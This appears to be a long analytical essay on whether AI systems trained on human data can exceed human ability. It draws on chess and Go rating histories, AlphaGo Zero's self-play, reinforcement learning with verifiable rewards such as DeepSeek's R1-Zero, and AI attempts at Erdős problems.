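A model can also do better than each of its sources by mostly copying each one on the subject it knows best. Lawyers write most of the text about law, and doctors write most of the text about medicine. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 40% of the time, while a doctor has the opposite scores. Each is right 65% of the time overall. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that copies the text in proportion is right 80% of the time on both subjects. If each writes half of the text on both subjects, the model is right 65% of the time, which is no better than the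 lawyer or the doctor.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with simulated experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was almost perfect, as long as the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. This method can make a model better than the best all-rounder, but not better than the best specialist in a given field. In the example, the model's answers about law would still be less accurate than the lawyer's.

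To surpass the specialists, a model has to combine facts that no single person knows all of. For example, one expert might know which country a person was born in and another might know that country's capital, but neither could name the capital of the person's birth country. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on separate facts of this kind, plus 80,000 examples that each combined facts known to the same expert. The model then correctly answered 34% of the questions that no expert could have answered, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules.

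Letting the model write down the intermediate step, such as the country, raised its score to over 60%. The model then only had to recall two facts in turn, each of which some expert had written about.

The same method could produce real discoveries. One paper might report that a compound blocks an enzyme, and another, in a different field, that a disease depends on that enzyme. A model that had read both could suggest the compound as a treatment before any person did, although someone would still have to test it. The task in the experiment was much easier, because the model had seen thousands of combinations of the same form. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover "skill discovery".

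### More computing at run time

A trained model can perform better with more time, more copies of itself, or a way to search through possible answers. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much search improves play in chess. Two programs chose moves either directly from a neural network's predictions or after 400 simulations of how the game might continue.

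| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 | 566 |

Both networks learned by self-play rather than from people, but search could presumably also improve a network that had copied human players. Search works well in chess because the program can apply the rules and estimate who is winning. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in nearly all realistic problems, including chess, unless something guides it towards promising options. A model writing a research plan has no equally reliable way to identify the best version.

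Without such a guide, a model can still try a problem many times and give its most common answer. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got competition maths problems wrong, its answers scattered over many values. The right answer can then be the most common one even if most attempts fail. But if the model never finds the right answer, more attempts of this kind won't help.

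Extra copies can also work on different parts of a problem. Genewein and colleagues note that running more copies does not make any one of them more intelligent. Still, they find it hard to argue that millions of human-level systems, each running far faster than today's, would fall short of superintelligence.

The main experiment by Ruoss and colleagues tested copying without this help. They used Stockfish 16, which searches before it judges a move, to score about 15 billion pairs of a position and a possible move. This would have taken one computer about 24 years. They then trained a model with 270 million weights to predict the scores. The model played the move with the highest predicted score, without searching.

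The model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. But in a tournament against other programs, it was rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish used to train it was rated 2711. That 412-point gap implies an expected score of only about 9% for the model against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues say that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a model that plays much better than the program it learns from.

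The chess models trained on weak players could play better than those players because the players made different mistakes, which the models could average out. Stockfish was a single, fairly consistent source, so its student had much less to average out. The student also had to judge each move without searching ahead, whereas Stockfish could search. Search added more points to AlphaZero and Leela than the 412 that separated the student from Stockfish, so a student with its own search might have closed the gap.

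The student's results against people show that a model can reach the level of very strong human players by copying a superhuman teacher, at least in fast games. Most subjects have no such teacher, and the best available source is a person.

### Forming new concepts

A model could become very good at combining and searching through human ideas without ever forming a new one. Newton explained the motion of the planets with a force that acts between all bodies, an idea that no table of their positions contained. If models can't form new ideas like this, they are limited to what can be reached with the concepts people already have, though that could still be far beyond what people have achieved.

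*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tried a version of the Brahe thought experiment by training a transformer on planetary orbits. The model predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. But when researchers tested what it had learned about forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the earlier researchers had set up the training. Those researchers had divided each axis of the map into 7,000 intervals and given each a random code, so the model started with no information about which intervals were next to each other. Liu and colleagues gave their model ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done with Brahe's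 data. When they also limited the model to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to a long stretch of the orbit, and instead formed an internal representation of the gravitational force, as in Newton's theory.

A transformer can therefore form Newton's concept, but it can also predict accurately without it. An AI that predicted Brahe's entries well might stop at Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues also knew which law they hoped to find. They argue, fairly, that their changes are simple and general, but someone studying an unknown law would not know which changes to make and might have to try many, which would make new concepts harder, though not impossible, to find.

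Another small experiment suggests that a model can know the history of science without being able to repeat it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights on pairs of competing explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether. The model had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence in new terms. It chose correctly 87% of the time when it could see the names, but only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the names were replaced. Even without the names, it got relativity right every time, because the formula revealed the answer. The test used only five cases, two of them invented, and a larger model might do better.

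A more direct test would be to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it could make the discovery itself. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model whose training text ends in 1913. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930. Someone could show TypewriterLM the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew about by then, and see whether it got anywhere near the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

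A success would count only if the training data contained no later text. TypewriterLM's developers check for such leaks by asking it about historical events after 1913. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because models of this kind are trained on far less text than modern ones.

### Which human level copying can pass

The table gives a judgement of how far each method could take a model trained on human work.

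| Method | Best all-rounder | Best specialist in a field | Everything people have worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying sources in proportion, all equally likely on every subject | No | No | No |
| Averaging out mistakes | Yes | Sometimes, if specialists' mistakes differ | No |
| Copying the right source on each subject | Yes | No, but it can come close | No |
| Combining facts from different people | Yes | Yes | Yes, for conclusions that follow from known facts |
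| Predicting what writers could not have predicted | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, though nobody has shown it for a general language model |
| Searching or making many attempts at run time | Yes | Yes, if the system can recognise a good answer | Yes, on the same condition |

The second premise is therefore false if "source" means the average writer, or even the most widely read person, but much more plausible if it means the best existing work on a particular task, which is the level that matters for the slowdown factor. Averaging and choosing the right source have the clearest experimental support, but they mostly bring a model up to that level. Methods that could take it further need more computation per answer, or a way to tell which new answers are right.

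## Chess and Go programs after they beat the champions

Chess and Go programs have what a system needs to go beyond its sources. They can use more computation on each move, and the result of the game shows which player did better. Long records of their performance, from before and after they overtook the best human players, can also show whether progress slowed at that point.

### Chess ratings before and after

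IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. A short match doesn't show which player is better overall, and Deep Blue was a supercomputer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the point when programs passed the best human players to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2902. The highest human rating is 2882, set by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives 2005, with a different program.

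Most of these ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The 1957 figure is less reliable because it comes from a chart in a book that gives no source for it.

| Date | Program | Rating | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | – |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | 31 |
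| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 58 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3238 | about 150 |
| 2020 | Best program on the list | 3558 | 27 |

From 2006 to 2020 the best program gained about 47 points a year, compared with 58 points a year between 1984 and 2006, so progress slowed by a factor of about 1.2. But if the measurement starts in 1957, the rate before the crossing was only 43 points a year, and the slowdown factor is about 0.9, which means progress sped up slightly.

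Chess programs' rate of improvement did not change around Deep Blue's match either. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that the best program on the SSDF list gained about 50 rating points a year, fairly smoothly, from 1985 to 2007.

Progress was much less smooth over the next few years. In 2008 the SSDF moved to faster computers at about the same time as Deep Rybka 3 took the lead, and the top rating on its list jumped. The new hardware explains only part of the jump, since ratings also rose sharply on other lists that had not changed hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts the jump as about four years of progress at once, in an otherwise regular record from 1984 to 2018.

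The ratings then levelled off a few hundred points above the best humans, and when Grace wrote in 2013, she saw no clear progress since the jump. The rise later resumed, and by 2019 the top rating was 3529.

Measured from 2008 instead of 2006, the later rate is 27 points a year, about half the rate before the crossing. Starting in 2008 exaggerates the slowdown because it is just after a jump, but the difference shows how much the result depends on the choice of dates.

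### Faster computers or better programs

Ratings could keep rising steadily even if software improved more slowly, as long as faster computers made up the difference. Grace estimated that hardware accounted for roughly half of the progress in chess, though the evidence was noisy. By that estimate, better software added about 25 rating points a year before programs overtook the champions.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of the chess program Stockfish. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the new one. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running the program. Software therefore contributed the equivalent of five doublings of computing power, and hardware contributed three. The post estimates that better algorithms explain 50–70% of the progress.

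Applying that share to the average gain of 47 points a year gives 23 to 33 points a year from software, so software seems to have improved about as fast after the crossing as before. The comparison is rough because the software share comes from one program and the average gain comes from a different set of years.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives hardware a much larger role. In its data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019, ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, and each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. Since the programs' computing power grew by 38% a year, this relationship would account for about 34 of the 37.6 points.

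But programmers were also improving their methods during those decades, so comparing ratings with computing power attributes any gains from software to hardware. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a study that found a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a personal computer from 1994. Deep Blue needed vastly more computing power to reach that level a few years later.

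Their data are more useful for judging whether rating points became harder to gain once programs passed the champions. With computing plotted on a logarithmic scale, a single straight line fits the ratings quite well, from novice level to far above Carlsen. Each point therefore took more computing than the one before, but this was as true of weak programs as of superhuman ones. The fit is not close enough to rule out a modest bend in the line.

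Grace describes experiments from the 1970s that suggest why points get harder to gain. A program needs to be roughly six times faster to look one level deeper into the possible moves. Versions of the program BELLE gained about 200 points for each extra level while rated between 1400 and 2000, and less above that. A rating of 2000 is more than 800 points below the best humans, so the gains from deeper search began to shrink long before programs caught up with them.

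### What a rating of 3500 means

With a draw counted as half a point, a lead of *d* Elo points gives the stronger player this expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 100 points to every program's rating would not change predictions for games between programs. Human and program ratings are therefore comparable only because people and programs have played each other, and few of those games are recent. The SSDF last adjusted its list to human results in 2000. Thompson and colleagues used games against people up to 2006 and games between programs after that.

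A 100-point error in the link between the two scales would move the date of the crossing by about two years but hardly change the rates before and after it. The size of the programs' lead is less certain. Stockfish's 2021 rating of 3547 implies that Carlsen would score about 2% against it, but that figure is extrapolated from games that mostly involve neither of them.

Even programs are hard to compare across rating lists, because the same program can have a different rating on each. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, announced updates to several lists from one group of testers, with separate ratings for slower games and for blitz.

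Draws distort the scale more as programs get stronger. In early 2026, Schröder, in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, tested Stockfish 18 against other leading programs, and 62% of the 27,000 games were draws. Against Stockfish 15, released in 2022, Stockfish 18 won 916 games, lost 142 and drew 1,942. Its score of 63% corresponds to a lead of about 92 points, or roughly 25 points for each year between the two versions. Counting only decisive games, it won 87%, which corresponds to a lead of about 324 points.

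Most experts think that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, and a program makes no losing mistake in half of its games, even a perfect opponent could score only 75% against it, which corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points. Programs' ratings therefore have to level off as they approach perfect play, regardless of how strong the best humans are.

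### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who surrounds more territory wins. Go has so many possible moves that the methods of Deep Blue's era worked poorly. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs gained an average of 84 Go Elo rating points a year from the 1970s onwards.

DeepMind's AlphaGo passed the best players in 2016 and 2017. Its early versions learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against themselves. In March 2016 the version now called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

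DeepMind then removed the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and knew only the rules. Its neural network looks at a position and produces two things, a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeated these steps:

1. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The network's probabilities guided this search towards promising moves.
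2. The search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone, and the program played it.
3. When the game ended, the rules determined the winner.
4. Training changed the network so that its probabilities moved closer to the results of the search, and its estimates closer to the actual winner.
5. If the new network won more than 55% of 400 test games against the best one so far, it took over the job of producing games.

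A better network made the search stronger, and the stronger search gave the network better moves to learn from. Researchers call this kind of loop *expert iteration*. The network always has better moves than its own to learn from, and they come from its own search instead of a person.

To compare self-play with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves in amateur games from an online Go server. The human-trained network was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours. After 36 hours, the self-taught network was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it played AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the match against Lee Sedol and won 100 games to 0. It used four of Google's specialised chips, compared with 48 for AlphaGo Lee.

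The human-trained network was still better at predicting human moves, even though the self-taught network played better. In games between professionals, it gave the highest probability to the move actually played in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. It is less clear which network better predicted the winners of professional games. According to the paper's main text, the human-trained network did, but the paper's table of errors shows a lower error for the self-taught network, 0.177 against 0.207.

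AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played previously unknown variations more often. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", a way of capturing stones that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them only late in its training.

The experiment doesn't show exactly how far a Go program can get by learning from people. The second network learned from amateurs, and professional games might have taken it further. AlphaGo Master is a better test of whether human games help in the long run. It used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. After 40 days and 29 million games of self-play, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master also used some hand-designed features, so starting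 from human games may not be why it lost.

### How fast Go programs improved after the crossing

Silver and colleagues rated the four versions in a tournament with five seconds per move. For comparison, the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* gives a rating of about 3,700 for Ke Jie, the best human player at the time.

| Version | Date | Rating | Points a month since the previous version |
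|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 119 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 112 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | October 2017 | 5,185 | 36 |

The dates are those of the matches, except for AlphaGo Zero, which is dated by its announcement (DeepMind, 2017). AlphaGo improved about as fast in the ten months after it reached the level of the best humans as in the five months before. The last step was slower, but even 36 points a month is about five times the long-run average of 84 points a year. Go programs improved much faster than that average around the time they passed the best humans, because a new method had arrived shortly before.

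These ratings can be unrealistically high when programs that learn by playing themselves mostly play closely related programs. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui, the European champion, and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players. But those matches involved only the two oldest versions, so the ratings of Master and Zero still depend on games between programs.

Progress slowed within a single training run. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and was beating AlphaGo Lee after a day and a half. The larger version took 40 days to get about 1,450 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game, so this slowdown can't have come from running out of human moves to copy. Progress that flattens out above human level is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a system has exhausted its human data.

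Much of the strength still came from search. Without it, the larger network was rated only 3,055, below AlphaGo Fan and well below the best human. Search added more than 2,000 points.

The short training times also depended on a large amount of computing. The three-day version played 4.9 million games, taking about 0.4 seconds for each move. If a game lasts around 200 moves, one machine would have needed about 12 years to play them all, so finishing in three days would take roughly 1,500 machines running at once. AlphaZero, which also started from the rules alone, became superhuman within 24 hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

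Later programs needed far less computing. KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019, also learned by self-play. By Wu's account, it surpassed a comparable program from Facebook after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips, using about a fiftieth as much computing as Facebook's program. So the computing needed to reach a fixed level can fall quickly in a field where human examples play almost no part.

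### How long the crossing took

If copying people makes AI improve quickly below human level, programs that don't copy people should take a long time to cross the human range, as chess and Go programs did. According to AI Impacts, chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to superhuman play. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reports that Go programs took more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017.

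Progress in image recognition was much faster. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained person on ImageNet, a test of naming what is in a photograph. Those programs learned from a very large set of pictures that people had labelled.

This contrast fits the argument that copying is fast, but it has other possible explanations. The gap between an untrained and a trained labeller is probably much narrower than the gap between a beginner and a world champion. Developers of image recognition also had far faster chips than the chess programmers of the 1960s. AlphaZero crossed the whole human range in chess within a day without copying anyone, so a crossing that takes many years may be due more to the methods and computers of the period than to the lack of human examples.

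After 2006, chess programs improved at between about half and slightly more than their earlier rate, depending on the dates compared. Go programs improved far faster after beating the champions than their long-run average. Neither record shows the general slowdown at the human frontier that the copying argument predicts for language models. This does not refute the argument, which predicts a slowdown only for systems that learn mainly from people. The small chess models trained on human games fit the prediction much better, since they stopped outperforming the players they learned from once those players were rated 1500.

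### People learning from programs

After programs surpassed the champions, human players could copy the programs' better play. In *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, Bilalic and Vaci (2024) analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite chess players and wrote that AI has arguably enhanced human performance instead of supplanting it. AI Impacts notes that Carlsen has called AlphaZero his "hero", and thinks the highest human rating is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs.

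Ratings are a poor measure of how much studying with programs has improved human play. If every grandmaster studies with the same programs and improves by the same amount, their results against one another stay the same, and so do their ratings. Researchers have to judge the quality of the players' moves instead.

In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The professionals made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, and they played novel moves more often. They may have improved partly for other reasons, but the timing fits the idea that a learner near its frontier improves faster again once it has a better teacher.

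The highest human rating had been rising slowly before then. Kasparov peaked at 2851 in 1999, and Carlsen's record fifteen years later was only 31 points higher, a gain of about two points a year. Programs were improving more than twenty times as fast.

### Why games are a favourable case

In late 2023 the journalist Timothy Lee argued that chess had misled people about AI. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, he points out that both chess players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple and leave nothing to chance. He argues that a program can therefore always get stronger with more computing or better algorithms. Lee thinks most important tasks, such as running an organisation or inventing a technology, depend at least as much on knowledge.

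Lee gives the example of a physics student who, like the calculus student, learns much more slowly once she reaches the frontier. If she got there by reading twenty textbooks, another 180 would mostly repeat what she already knows. Lee expects AI to level off near human ability on many tasks for the same reason. He doesn't think people have any "special sauce". He accepts that AI may eventually surpass them at almost everything, and his claim is about how and how quickly that would happen.

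The part of his argument about visible boards and fixed rules is weaker, because self-play can also suit games with luck and hidden information. Silver and colleagues list earlier programs that reached high levels through self-play in backgammon, which uses dice, and in Scrabble and poker, where players can't see what their opponents hold.

A computer can simulate these games exactly, as it can chess and Go. AlphaGo Zero used the rules to work out what position each move would lead to and who had won at the end. It could therefore look ahead without getting the rules wrong, and it got a correct result from every finished game without asking a person. The developers could also easily test whether a change had helped by playing the new version against the old one a few hundred times.

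The programs could also practice quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. The developers wanted the programs to win under the rules, so the goal never changed. By contrast, a company that trained an AI to run a business would first have to decide what counts as success, and might wait years to see it.

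Lee's objection is strongest here. He notes that Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials while looking for a good light-bulb filament, and that startups often can't tell whether people want a product until they build it and try to sell it. Thinking harder can reduce the number of trials, but it can't always replace them. If testing one filament took a day, 4.9 million tests would take one laboratory more than 13,000 years.

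## Learning from answers that can be checked

A computer can usually check a proof or run a program's tests much faster than anyone can run a physical experiment, such as testing a light-bulb filament. A language model can therefore practise mathematics and programming much as AlphaGo Zero practised Go, except that its reward comes from the check instead of the game's final score. A reward from an automatic check is called a *verifiable reward*.

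### Expert iteration

AlphaGo Zero's training was a form of expert iteration, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) tested on the board game Hex. In expert iteration, a neural network (the "apprentice") learns from the moves that a search (the "expert") finds. The method needs both because, according to *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), a search finds a strong move in one position but learns nothing that applies to others. The network can apply what it has learned to positions it has never seen.

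A language model has no short list of legal moves to search through. *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, instead used questions with known answers to pick out a model's better attempts. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes the loop in four steps:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each question.
2. A filter keeps only the reasoning that led to the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it sees the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it.
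4. The developers train the model on the reasoning from both steps, and the loop starts again.

A model can learn from answers that can be checked without anyone writing worked solutions. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), this method improved a model about as much as fine-tuning improved one 30 times larger.

The loop can't start with a model that never succeeds. GPT-2, a small early language model, couldn't start it even in arithmetic. The method also works poorly on yes-or-no questions. A model that guesses at random on 1,000 of them gets about 500 right, so the filter keeps about 500 worthless explanations. If the answers were whole numbers from 0 to 999, it would keep about one. The hints in the third step only work for questions that someone has already answered, so they can't help a model go beyond what humans know.

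### How R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the model that learned to reason through RL alone, is the best-documented example of training with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek started from a model pretrained mostly on human text and repeated these steps:

1. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of 512 attempts.
2. A program checked each attempt. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases. Attempts also earned a reward for following the required format.
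3. The training procedure compared each attempt's reward with those of the other 15 attempts at the same question.
4. It then changed the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The size of each change depends on the attempt's *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all of them get the same format reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

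DeepSeek limited how much one update could change the model's choices. It also penalised the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself, and replaced that copy with a newer one every 400 steps.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 208,000 different questions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's score on the AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's. The model's reasoning also grew much longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers and the right format.

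DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model in long training can learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes. But because DeepSeek relied on simple checks, R1-Zero improved mainly at what they covered. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer and was still limited at writing and open-ended questions. It was also still catching up with people, since someone had already solved every AIME problem.

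### When success is rare

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance per attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 63% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 256 attempts, the model will therefore usually learn from a problem it solves 1% of the time. With R1-Zero's 16 attempts, it would learn nothing from that problem 85% of the time. If the model has no chance of solving a problem, it will never produce a success to learn from, however many attempts the developer runs.

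For many hard problems, the chance of a correct solution is too small for any budget, though it is never zero, because even random words would eventually spell one out. A developer can get around this by training the model on easier problems first. If that practice raises the chance on a hard problem from 0.01% to 1%, a group of 16 attempts contains a success about one time in seven instead of one time in 600. This requires problems of intermediate difficulty, which people or AI systems have to create near the limit of human ability.

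### Does RL add ability or only reliability?

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that R1-Zero learned to solve new problems, or that it became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish these possibilities using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

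Researchers compared base models with versions of them trained by reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics tests mainly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

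A hypothetical example with two problems shows how RL can raise one score and lower the other:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL makes the approach that works on problem A much more common. If problem B needs a different approach, the model may stop trying it.

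With hundreds of attempts, the base models might have reached some correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest questions that the models had solved on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 questions, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six clear cases, and the RL-trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but they suggest that luck doesn't explain the result.

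Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL methods they tested mostly make a model's existing abilities more reliable. If that is true of all RL, what a model has learned from human data limits how far RL can take it. They don't claim that it is true of all RL, and they suggest that larger-scale training or more interaction with an environment might take models further.

Greater reliability may also produce new abilities. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about one in a million. If RL on shorter problems raises its reliability to 95% a step, the chance rises to 36%, even though the model could already do every step. A test would largely miss this kind of gain if the base model could already solve its problems within a few hundred attempts.

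Researchers at Nvidia challenged this conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a mix of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some maths tests where it was already strong, the trained model did no better with many attempts, and sometimes did worse, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model was a distilled version of R1, so it had already learned from a stronger model.

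*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used invented reasoning tasks so the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen in pretraining. RL produced real gains, measured with 128 attempts per problem, only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were hard but within the model's reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model, using a curriculum to control which problems it practises on.

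The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because RL seems to add little when a model practises on problems it can already solve, and more when it practises at the edge of its ability. But the published experiments use fairly small models and problems with known solutions, so they can't show how far RL can take models beyond what the best humans can do.

### From known answers to open problems

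Open problems have no answer key, so their solutions have to be checked another way. Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in the programming language Lean, in enough detail for a computer to check every step. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) trained a model to write Lean proofs of school competition problems. Each proof the model found became training data for the next round, as in expert iteration.

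Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied a similar method on a much larger scale, with a search modelled on AlphaZero's. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Lean checked AlphaProof's proofs and two mathematicians marked them. But people had first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours in total. The problems were also within human ability, because the people who set them knew the answers.

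AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, beat existing human results on some problems. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go into later prompts. The model's weights don't change, so this resembles the expert's search without the apprentice's training. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method derived from a 1969 algorithm. Google DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about three quarters of them and improved on it on about a fifth. A computer can confirm that such a solution works, but not that it is the best possible. Google DeepMind did not report the cost of each improvement.

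Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that this approach suits only problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to test, such as an algorithm or a counterexample. Most open problems require a general proof. Lean can check those too, provided that the problem as stated in Lean matches the original.

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran a proof-searching system on 353 Lean statements based on open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. It resolved nine of them. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine came from seven problems, of which the system had unambiguously resolved four. The rest included variants, parts of a problem and a statement that depended on what Erdős had meant by "density".

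A correct proof may also not be new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had instead found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the main website on these problems, had missed.

By August 2026, OpenAI had stronger evidence. An early version of GPT-6 Astra produced OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with Lean proofs. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who took the $2,000 to be the price of each solution rather than of all ten, noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems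 it had tried without success. If it had tried 1,000 problems at $200 each, the ten solutions would have cost $20,000 apiece.

### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark avoids this difficulty by fixing the list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on his website that were still open in August 2026. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

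A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with one attempt, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate program confirms that the model has proved the exact statement and hasn't added assumptions or tampered with the check.

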